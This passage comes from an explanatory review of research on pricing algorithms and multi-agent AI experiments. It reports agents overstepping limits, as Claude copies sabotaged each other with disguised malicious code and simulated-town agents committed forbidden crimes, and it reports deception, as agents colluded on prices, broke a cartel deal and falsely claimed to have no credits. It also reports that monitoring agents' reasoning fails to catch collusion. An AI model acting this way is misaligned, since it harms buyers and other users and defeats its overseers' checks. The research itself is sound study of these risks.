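Werner's market also had two people and one program, yet prices there fell. The difference in the programs' rules probably explains why. If one person charges the high price and the other does not, Normann and Sternberg's algorithm still charges the high price half the time, which gives the cooperative person some support, whereas Werner's program would charge 1. Knowing that a market contains an algorithm is therefore not enough to predict whether prices will rise. Normann and Sternberg wrote their algorithm's cooperative rule themselves,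 so their result shows that such a rule can raise prices, but not that programs learn one.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted the software, or when, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks (abrupt and lasting changes) in features of each station's pricing that such software should alter. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the inference.

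A simple before-and-after comparison could still be misleading, because a station might adopt software when local conditions are already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a decision for the whole brand is less likely to be a response to conditions at one station. The result could still be distorted if headquarters also affected margins in other ways, such as by introducing a new pricing policy at the same time.

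Margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, rose after stations adopted the software, but only at those with local competitors. Stations without competitors are a rough negative control, since they have nobody to collude with. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins at these stations should have risen too.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. A 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors found that adoption raised margins by 9 percent on average at stations with competitors. In two-station markets, margins did not change when one station adopted and rose by 28 percent when both did. Frick, citing a 2023 version of the study, describes the increase among nearby adopters as almost a third. The margin is only part of the pump price, so the price rose by a smaller percentage.

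The increase was gradual and took about two years. Frick takes this as a sign that the algorithms were learning, but also notes that human sellers took about as long to learn to collude in Byrne and de Roos's study of petrol stations in an Australian city. The German delay could therefore reflect station managers learning how their rivals' new software behaved.

In a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the economists who worked on the study, conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

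### Simple rules on Amazon and Bol.com

Musolff studied simpler pricing software, using the prices that independent sellers set on Amazon. According to Normann and Sternberg's summary, the study found that handing pricing to simple algorithms can help sellers collude tacitly, because it reduces the strategies available to them. For example, a seller whose software immediately matches every price cut can no longer let a rival undercut it, so the rival has little to gain from cutting its price.

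Rules of this kind are common. Normann and Sternberg cite Wieting and Sapi's study of Bol.com, a large marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. The study describes the pricing software there as mostly a limited set of if-then statements. Werner cites a survey of companies that sell pricing tools to online sellers. Of the companies surveyed, 44 percent offered less sophisticated methods such as fixed rules, and 27 percent claimed that their tools learn by themselves.

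The evidence from Amazon therefore supports concern about automated pricing more than it supports the claim that programs learn to collude. People wrote or chose the pricing rules, even if none of them planned the prices that resulted when several sellers' rules interacted.

### What price records leave open

Researchers studying real markets usually see prices, and sometimes costs and sales, but not the software that sets the prices. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), Assad and colleagues note that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. A structural break in a station's pricing data suggests that the station changed how it sets prices, but doesn't show which method it adopted. A rule that matches rivals' prices, a neural network that predicts demand and a Q-learning program could all produce similar patterns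 in the data.

Prices are also not enough to establish whether software learned a strategy by itself. A gradual rise in margins would look much the same if the supplier updated the program, managers adjusted its settings, or more stations began using it. Clark and Ershov also raise the possibility that firms adopting the same software collude, which would not require independent learning. Distinguishing these explanations would require the software's code, training records and history of settings.

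Punishment is even harder to identify. A real petrol station usually cuts its price for a reason, such as cheaper fuel or weak demand, unlike a program in a forced-deviation test, and its neighbour often faces the same conditions. If the neighbour cuts its price too, it may be retaliating, competing for customers or passing on the same fall in costs. Where a threat of punishment works well, firms rarely undercut each other, so there are few cuts to study. A station that agreed to cut its price on randomly chosen days would give much better evidence.

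Researchers also cannot hold a real firm's strategy fixed and calculate the best reply to it, so they cannot tell whether a rival has overlooked a profitable price cut. High margins in real markets could come from genuine collusion, spurious collusion or neither. Werner mentions two other possible causes of higher prices that economists have proposed: better predictions of demand, and software that credibly commits a firm to a pricing strategy.

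### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Laboratory and field results match most closely in markets with two firms. In Werner's laboratory, the average price with one pricing program and one person was about the same as with two people, while two programs raised it nearly to the monopoly level. In Germany, margins rose only when both stations adopted a program. Werner points out this similarity, which is good evidence that results from simulations where every firm uses a program do not carry over to markets where only one does.

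The match is weaker evidence about why prices rise, because genuine and spurious collusion both predict little change with one adopter and higher prices with two. Spurious collusion needs two adopters because a competent rival would take customers from a program that charged too much by mistake.

The laboratory results match the German data less well for markets with three firms. German margins rose when all three stations adopted pricing software, although their managers presumably had years of experience, whereas in Werner's experiment three programs charged no more than three experienced people. Normann and Sternberg found higher prices when only one firm used an algorithm, but in Germany one adopter was not enough to raise margins. The German stations' software may have followed different rules from either laboratory algorithm.

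The simulations differ most from the market data in how much time the programs need. German stations changed their prices about once an hour on average, so two years is about 17,500 periods. The 2020 programs needed roughly 50 times as many, and Frick's soft actor-critic programs about three times as many. Frick's fastest learners would have been quick enough, but they did not punish price cuts.

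Suppliers could have avoided the delay by training their software in advance. This is consistent with Werner's description of petrol-pricing software as learning from existing data sets and not by trial and error in the market. But if the software was already trained when it was introduced, its own learning cannot explain why margins took two years to rise.

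## Pricing experiments with language models

The Q-learning programs of 2020 needed about 850,000 periods to settle. A large language model is trained before it enters the market, so an agent built on one can start from a written description of its task. Language-model agents have settled on high prices within 30 to 200 periods, which is one to eight days at one price an hour, so the objection that no firm would wait 850,000 periods does not apply to them. But the experimenter now chooses the wording of the prompt, the information it includes about the future, and the model. The model's training text also includes material on price competition, so the agent may use a strategy that nobody put in the prompt.

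### GPT-4 in the 2020 market

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) placed two agents in the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 periods. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller. In each period, an agent received its unit cost, the prices and its own results from up to 100 earlier periods, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The prompt did not give the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a program.

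The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt added only an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt added a suggestion to consider aggressive options and a note that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the profit gain was 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The prompts differed in what they emphasised, and the extra information in the undercutting prompt does not explain the gap. Agents with the profit prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price would usually sell more.

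An auction experiment isolated the effect of wording better, because its two prompts differed in a single clause. Two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Each agent kept an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value as profit when the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 percent when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

In another change of wording, Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner "is always preferred to profit received later". This had almost no effect on prices, and the average stayed at 1.69. It was a weak test of whether impatience reduces collusion, because the statement is true for every discount factor below 1, including the 0.95 used in the 2020 simulations.

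In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79, but the profit gain was only 0.43. The gain would have been 0.89 if both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, so prices must have varied a good deal between firms, periods or runs.

### Concern about price wars

In the agents' written plans, 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. This might help explain the high prices, but such sentences were rare, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its price. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the sentences affected pricing. They returned each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again.

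Over 3,024 trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original, or about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered the price by 0.038. Both versions erased the other notes, so the difference between them came from the sentences. The plans therefore influenced prices, at least early in a run.

The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price responded to its rival's previous price. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent given the profit prompt lowered its next price by about 0.010, and the effect faded over later periods. An agent given the undercutting prompt lowered its price by only 0.002. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with a reward–punishment scheme.

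Retaliation that mild would not deter a firm from cutting its price. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single period. It gains about 0.028 according to the demand formula, while the average response under the profit prompt costs it about 0.011 over all later periods. Agents might react more strongly to larger or repeated cuts. The researchers could easily settle this with a forced-deviation test, because they can already return a run to any earlier period.

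### Agents that differ in patience or information

Tsoukalas, Jussi Keppo and two co-authors asked whether high prices persist when the two agents differ. The agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason in writing before it answers. The prompt stated a discount factor, which was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the agents' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods.

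The researchers first gave the model the demand formula and asked for the best price in a single round. In the competitive version, its answers were within 5 percent of the correct price in 46 of 50 trials for one seller and 42 of 50 for the other. When it acted as a monopolist selling two products, its answers were that close in 48 of 50 trials. But a 5 percent margin is too wide to distinguish competitive from monopoly pricing in this experiment. A unit costs 3, the competitive price is about 3.12 and the monopoly price is about 3.15, so the margin around either price includes both the other price and the cost.

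In the main market, two myopic agents charged an average of 1.472, almost exactly the competitive price. This negative control is a better check, and it shows that the high prices of patient pairs depended on the discount factor in the prompt.

| Pair of agents | Average price | Above the competitive price | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 159 periods |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
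| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program with a fixed strategy | 1.51 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 1,000 |

Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and information weaken collusion. Prices clearly fell, but the remaining increase was probably not collusion. In the run they describe for the patient and myopic pair, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic agent about 1.60. The myopic agent would have earned about 1 percent more by charging 1.55. Punishment cannot deter a myopic agent from cutting its price, so this one had set its price slightly too high by mistake.

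Something similar happened when only one agent could see its rival's prices. The agent without this data chose 1.60 in round 2 and kept that price, while the other settled at 1.55, close to its best reply. The first agent could have earned about 3 percent more by charging 1.51. The researchers say this experiment supports the US government's case against RealPage, which was about the use of competitors' private data in pricing software. But a ban on sharing such data would affect every firm, and the researchers did not test a pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices. When Eschenbaum and colleagues hid rivals' prices from both Q-learning programs, prices often stayed high.

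The Q-learning results are the hardest to interpret. The researchers report an average price for most pairs but the lowest price in the last period for pairs that never met the 5 percent condition, which makes those markets look more competitive. The Q-learning programs may also have learned little, because their exploration faded a thousand times as fast as at the main 2020 setting and each program made only about 250 random choices in all its training. They also faced an unfamiliar rival, which is enough to end collusion between two frozen Q-learning programs. The experiment therefore does not show that a difference in algorithms caused the results.

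### Why three agents charged more than two

With three patient agents, prices averaged 36 percent above the competitive level, compared with 22 percent for two. The figure then fell to 11 percent with four agents and 3 percent with five. All four percentages use the two-firm competitive price of 1.47, although that price falls as firms are added. For the same market with three firms, *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) gives a competitive price of 1.37 and a monopoly price of 2.00. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives 1.33 and 2.05 for four firms, and the demand formula gives 1.31 and 2.10 for five. The correct benchmarks change the results considerably:

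| Agents | Average price | Increase as reported | Increase over the correct competitive price | Profit gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest price in the last period) | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

Even the lowest price that five agents charged was therefore well above the competitive level, and four agents raised prices by as large a percentage as two did. Collusion still seems to weaken with more than three agents, but much less than it appeared to in the original figures.

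Prices rose from 1.80 with two agents to 2.00 with three, partly because a third product gives buyers another option. Fewer of them then leave the market at any given price, which raises the monopoly price from 1.92 to 2.00. That accounts for less than half of the rise in the agents' prices. The rest may reflect a preference for round numbers. Two dollars is an obvious price for three sellers to settle on without talking, and it is also the exact monopoly price in this market. The ten runs with three agents varied very little, so chance differences between runs are an unlikely explanation. But every run used the same model and much the same prompt, and another model might settle on a different price.

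### Telling agents not to collude

Tsoukalas and colleagues repeated the two-firm experiments with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, and then added an instruction to avoid collusion. The profit gains below assume that both firms charge the average price.

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Average price | Profit gain | Price when told not to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
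| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Unequal data | 2.09 | 0.83 | 1.44 |
| Both myopic | 1.05 | −1.75 | 1.03 |

Prices were highest when both agents were patient, which the researchers interpret as the same pattern as before, with differences between agents weakening collusion. The profits support nearly the opposite conclusion, because two patient agents priced so far above the monopoly level that they earned little more than competing firms would. Differences between the agents brought prices closer to the monopoly level and raised profits.

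The myopic pairs also raise doubts about how well the model was optimising. At a price of 1.05, each firm earned about 0.023 per period. Either could have earned more than three times as much by raising only its own price to about 1.33. GPT-5-mini's prices were far from the competitive price in a setting where DeepSeek-R1 found it.

Telling patient agents not to collude therefore stopped the high prices, but it produced prices near cost instead of ordinary competition. The instruction may also work only in some settings. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied agents that choose how much of two products to sell. According to Lee, an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion in that study but a prohibition in the prompt did not, even though GPT-5-mini was one of the three models.

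### Newer models and mixed markets

In September 2026, Lee tested four inexpensive models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek families, in a four-firm version of the market. Lee set each model to reason as little as possible and gave it a shortened version of the profit prompt. Each mix of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. When all four firms used the same model, the average profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT.

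The GPT firms charged 2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price, and lost customers. A study that reported only profits would have misclassified them as competitive.

Opening prices mattered a great deal. In every run, each Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and each Claude agent at 2.50, whatever models its rivals used. Prices then usually fell for up to 30 periods before levelling off. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, they stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the profit it would have made at competitive prices. The agents in the all-Gemini runs were coordinated from the first period, before any had seen a rival's price, because they were copies of one model.

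Once prices had settled, agents usually did not punish a rival for undercutting them. After period 30, Claude agents lowered their price 18 percent of the time in the period after a rival undercut them. Gemini agents did so 22 percent of the time, and the other two about 30 percent. A firm that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 if the others did not react. Most of the cuts Lee observed were probably smaller, but if larger ones drew as little response, the agents were passing up an easy gain, and their high prices would be spurious collusion.

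Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents had a profit gain of 0.92, higher than in markets with either model alone, while markets with one agent of each kind averaged 0.02. Averaged over all combinations, mixed markets did not differ significantly from single-model markets. This limits the advice of Tsoukalas and colleagues that regulators encourage a variety of algorithms, because the effect depends on which models are combined. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that sellers' deployment choices also affect prices, so auditing only the prompt and the model is not enough.

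Lee calls the tendency to collude a fixed characteristic of the model, but the experiment used only one prompt and one level of reasoning. Fish and colleagues had already shown that changing the prompt can greatly affect prices, so the four models may rank differently under another prompt.

### What prices and reasoning text can establish

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose to measure outcomes rather than identify mechanisms. They argue that high prices harm buyers whatever produced them, and that regulators cannot observe the reasoning of human executives either. Measuring outcomes is a sound way to assess harm, but it gives little help in choosing a remedy, because the right remedy depends on the mechanism. A rule that prevents punishment, for example, does nothing about agents that all start from the same high price.

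The researchers' own conclusions also go beyond outcomes. They attribute the low prices against Q-learning programs to those programs' inability to interpret signals, but the prices do not show this. A researcher can learn how an agent behaves without knowing how it works inside, for instance by using a forced-deviation test.

The reasoning text that many models write before choosing a price is a less reliable guide. In the five-agent market, the agents wrote about avoiding price wars just as those in high-priced markets did. Half of Lee's all-DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price, yet the agents described that outcome as tacit collusion. The Gemini agents stuck at 3.00 described their unprofitable price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Such text shows which ideas a model connects with its situation. It becomes evidence about causes when researchers change the text and the price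 changes too, as in the experiment with inserted plans.

Innocent-sounding text also does not rule out collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that monitoring the reasoning of pricing agents cannot detect it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether it would help a user collude, it replied that it would not.

The text also cannot show whether an agent worked out a strategy or remembered one. Lee's prompt did not mention coordination, yet words such as "collusion" appeared in 21 to 34 percent of the notes from three of the four models. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that published work on antitrust, including their own paper, influences how models set prices. The market is also well known, and a model familiar with the research could recall that its competitive and monopoly prices are 1.47 and 1.92. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different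 runs, which guards against recalled numbers but not recalled strategies. Buyers pay the same price whether an agent recalls a strategy or works it out, but an agent that repeats a textbook strategy is weak evidence that collusion emerges from interaction. Experiments on social conventions face the same problem.

### Agents that can exchange messages

In all the experiments above, agents could communicate only through their prices. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents also had a private channel. They began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

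An explicit agreement like this is much easier to identify than tacit collusion, but it is also less surprising, since the experimenters supplied the channel. Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without the channel, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Its account does not give the prices, the competitive benchmark or the number of runs. Identical prices are not enough to show collusion, because competing firms with the same product and costs also charge identical prices.

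The sabotage that Anthropic reported came from a separate experiment with no market in it. The experimenters told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, agents disabled one another's accounts, shut down competing processes and planted disguised malicious code. The experimenters created the conflict by giving the agents incompatible goals, but did not tell them to attack. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

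Simulated shops give agents more freedom than a pricing game. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Its tasks include managing stock, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A competitive version puts several models in the same location and lets them email one another, trade and send money. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in this version.

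In a July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed to sell a bottled drink that cost each of them $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch summary that Reece (2026) quotes. The agents had no way to enforce the agreement, and giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin could win GPT-5.6 Sol customers from both rivals.

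Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in the test where each model runs its shop alone. In the competitive round, according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement and finished narrowly first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

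How often models form such cartels seems to vary. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. These tests measure whether a model will propose or join an explicit agreement when it can send messages. They are more detailed than a table of past prices but not necessarily closer to real commerce. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that the models knew they were in a simulation.

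## Conventions, cooperation and communication in other multi-agent experiments

In pricing experiments, economists can calculate what competing firms would charge and how much a firm would gain by undercutting. Experiments on conventions, cooperation or communication rarely have such a benchmark, but their results depend on many of the same design choices, including what each agent can see, whom it meets and how the prompt describes the task.

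### Agents that agree on a name

A convention is an arbitrary choice that works as long as everyone makes it, such as driving on the left. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language-model agents can form one without central direction. In their main experiment, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. The simulation repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a population.

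The researchers ran this game 20 to 40 times with each of four models, and whole populations came to use a single letter. This happened by about round 15 with three of the models, but took longer with Llama 2, the least advanced. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus, as did agents choosing from 26 letters.

The choice of labels affected which letter became the convention. When the list included the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. In a game with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But by their third interaction they chose it 56.3 percent of the time, and their populations tended to settle on M.

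The agents' rapid consensus must come from how they use their earlier history, because their reactions to the latest result cannot explain it. In their second interaction, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. If they always did so, an agent choosing Q and one choosing M would swap letters after meeting. The number of agents on each letter would never change, so the population would never agree.

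Longer histories also produced the bias. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 84.8 percent of trials, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1 percent. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that tests of isolated agents can miss biases that appear in groups. That is true of a test with an empty history, but the researchers found the cause of the bias by measuring how a single model responds to the eight most likely two-step histories, so a more thorough test of one agent would have revealed it.

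They also tested how many agents it took to overturn a convention by always choosing the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3, or one agent out of 48, to 67 percent with Llama 2. But the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, played in a population twice as large, and faced a different time limit, so differences between the models may not explain the whole range.

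### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions emerged spontaneously. They argue that the simulation's code shortens an agent's list of options to the matched letter after a success, so the agent would repeat it automatically. The standard naming game has such a rule, and Flint Ashery and colleagues simulated that game for comparison. The objection does not fit well with their account of the language-model agents, in which the prompt offered the full list every time and agents that had matched on Q switched to M in 94 percent of trials after a single mismatch.

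The broader objection is that a language model's training data probably includes writing about coordination games, so the model may be repeating published findings instead of discovering a convention. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting that the players would converge.

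This shows that the models can recall relevant theory when asked, but not that they use it while playing. The rules also describe 100 rounds with one partner, and the GPT-4.1 answer that Barrie and Törnberg print predicts that two players will settle on a shared choice. It doesn't explain how 24 agents who keep changing partners would do so, and the swapping example shows that advice to repeat a successful choice isn't enough.

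Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*, accept that contamination is a real concern and may hinder some experiments. They argue that researchers can still study self-organisation and how it differs between models. The collective bias supports their argument, since nothing in the theory of coordination games favours M over Q. The agents' habits must come from training in some way, because an untrained model could not play, but the experiment shows what outcome those habits produce in a group.

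The objection is much stronger against a claim that language models organise themselves as people do. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the labels would help, because a model could still recognise the game's structure. They suggest inventing a game that cannot have appeared in the training data, or strictly controlling that data.

### A thousand agents without rewards

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed both the points and the memory. Half the agents start with one meaningless option and half with another. The simulation picks one agent at a time, shows it everyone else's current choice and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt does not tell it to agree with the others.

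For nine of the ten models they tested, the same formula gave a good approximation of an agent's choice. If $m$ is the share of the group supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, an agent picks the first option with probability

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(\beta m)\right].$$

The researchers call $\beta$ the majority force. When the group is split 60 to 40, an agent with $\beta=1$ joins the majority about 60 percent of the time, and one with $\beta=3.75$ does so about 82 percent of the time.

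The formula also shows why large groups are harder to unite. Once everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, and this number falls below one only when

$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N.$$

The threshold for the majority force is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that the largest group that can readily agree is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

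The evidence is much better for small groups than for large ones. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model with groups of 50 agents. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. To measure how long agreement takes, they ran five simulations for most group sizes, but for GPT-4 Turbo they ran only three with 500 agents and one with 1,000. They inferred from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force that 1,000 of its agents could agree.

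The option labels affected the results here too. When the researchers named the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted, even after repeated swapping of the names. The researchers therefore used the letters k and z instead. Rewording the prompt made little difference to the most advanced models.

A more important choice was to show each agent the whole group's opinions. Agents that always picked the more common option would agree almost at once, however large the group. The experiment therefore mainly tests conformity to a visible majority, while agents in the naming game had to build a convention from a few private encounters. Poor counting does not seem to explain the limits on group size, because the models' accuracy on simple counting tasks did not change much with the length of the list.

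*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo warns that well-aligned agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment could not test this because neither option was right or wrong. De Marzo also told Öz that the results do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

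### Cooperation when resources are scarce

Earlier work on cooperation used agents that learned from scratch. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in simple video games. Each agent used deep Q-learning and treated the other as part of its environment. In the game Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Either player can fire a beam, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the researchers used its frequency to measure aggression.

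Agents learned to fire at each other often when apples were scarce and seldom when they were plentiful. If apples grow back faster than two agents can collect them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival and wastes the time spent aiming. The experimenters' choice of regrowth rate therefore largely determined how much conflict they saw.

The size of the agents' neural networks also mattered. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. The researchers attribute this to larger networks helping agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, that is aiming at a moving rival rather than collecting apples, and in Wolfpack it is hunting together rather than alone. A researcher who had run only Gathering might have concluded that more capable agents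 are more hostile.

Results with language models are similarly inconsistent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reviews several recent tests. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering often contributed little to a shared fund and avoided a group that punished free-riders, while some models without that training joined the group and cooperated. Vallinder and Hughes found that cooperation differed by model in a game where agents decide how much to donate to one another, and that letting agents punish others at their own expense helped only one model's population.

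In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on sharing a resource that runs out if agents take too much, such as fish in a lake. Across three scenarios, 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse. They also found that agents managed the resource significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The original failures therefore do not show that the models were unable to cooperate.

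Changing the story around a game can have similar effects even when the payoffs stay the same. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, presented four two-player games as different situations, such as diplomacy between countries or a casual friendship. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the story, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both the story and the payoffs. A cooperation rate measured with only one wording therefore describes a model poorly.

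Cooperation also depends on the rules of interaction. Hyland-Wood et al. describe CoopEval, a comparison in which contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. The weak effect of repeated play fits the mild retaliation that Fish et al. and Lee observed among price-setting language models.

### Messages that change nothing

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, showed that a common test of whether agents are communicating can give the wrong result. They trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which each could send a message before acting. The messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent.

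Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which messages relate to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. Researchers can measure signalling by the mutual information between a message $m$ and the sender's action $a$:

$$I(m;a)=\sum_{m,a}p(m,a)\log_2\frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}.$$

The mutual information between a message and the action that follows is zero if the message gives no information about the action. It is one bit if the message perfectly predicts which of two equally common actions follows.

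Applying the formula to the receiver's action doesn't solve the problem. Suppose both agents can see which of two equally likely games they are about to play, and a different action is best for both agents in each game. The sender transmits message 1 before the first game and message 2 before the second, and both agents choose the best action. The message then shares one bit of information with each agent's action, as it would under perfect communication, even if the receiver ignores the message and chooses its action only from seeing the game.

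An intervention can tell these cases apart. The researcher replaces message 1 with message 2, keeps everything else the receiver sees the same, and checks whether the receiver's action changes. In this example it does not. Lowe and colleagues call the measure of this effect the causal influence of communication. They traced the uninformative signalling in their own experiment largely to the agents' use of the same neural network layers to produce both messages and actions. Training those layers to choose good actions also put information about the actions into the messages.

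The forced-deviation test in pricing follows the same logic, as does the experiment in which Fish and colleagues replaced their agents' written plans.

### Simulated towns with different fates

Simulated towns give agents far more freedom than a matrix game does. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns that the startup Emergence AI ran for 15 days each. Each town had ten agents, and the roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents could talk, vote, write laws and trade credits, and they had to spend credits to recharge their energy. They could also punch one another, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

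The table combines figures from Akkil and colleagues with the crime totals for the single-model towns in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026).

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Violations per 100 actions | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5.3 | 3 |
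| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | about 1.4 | 7 |

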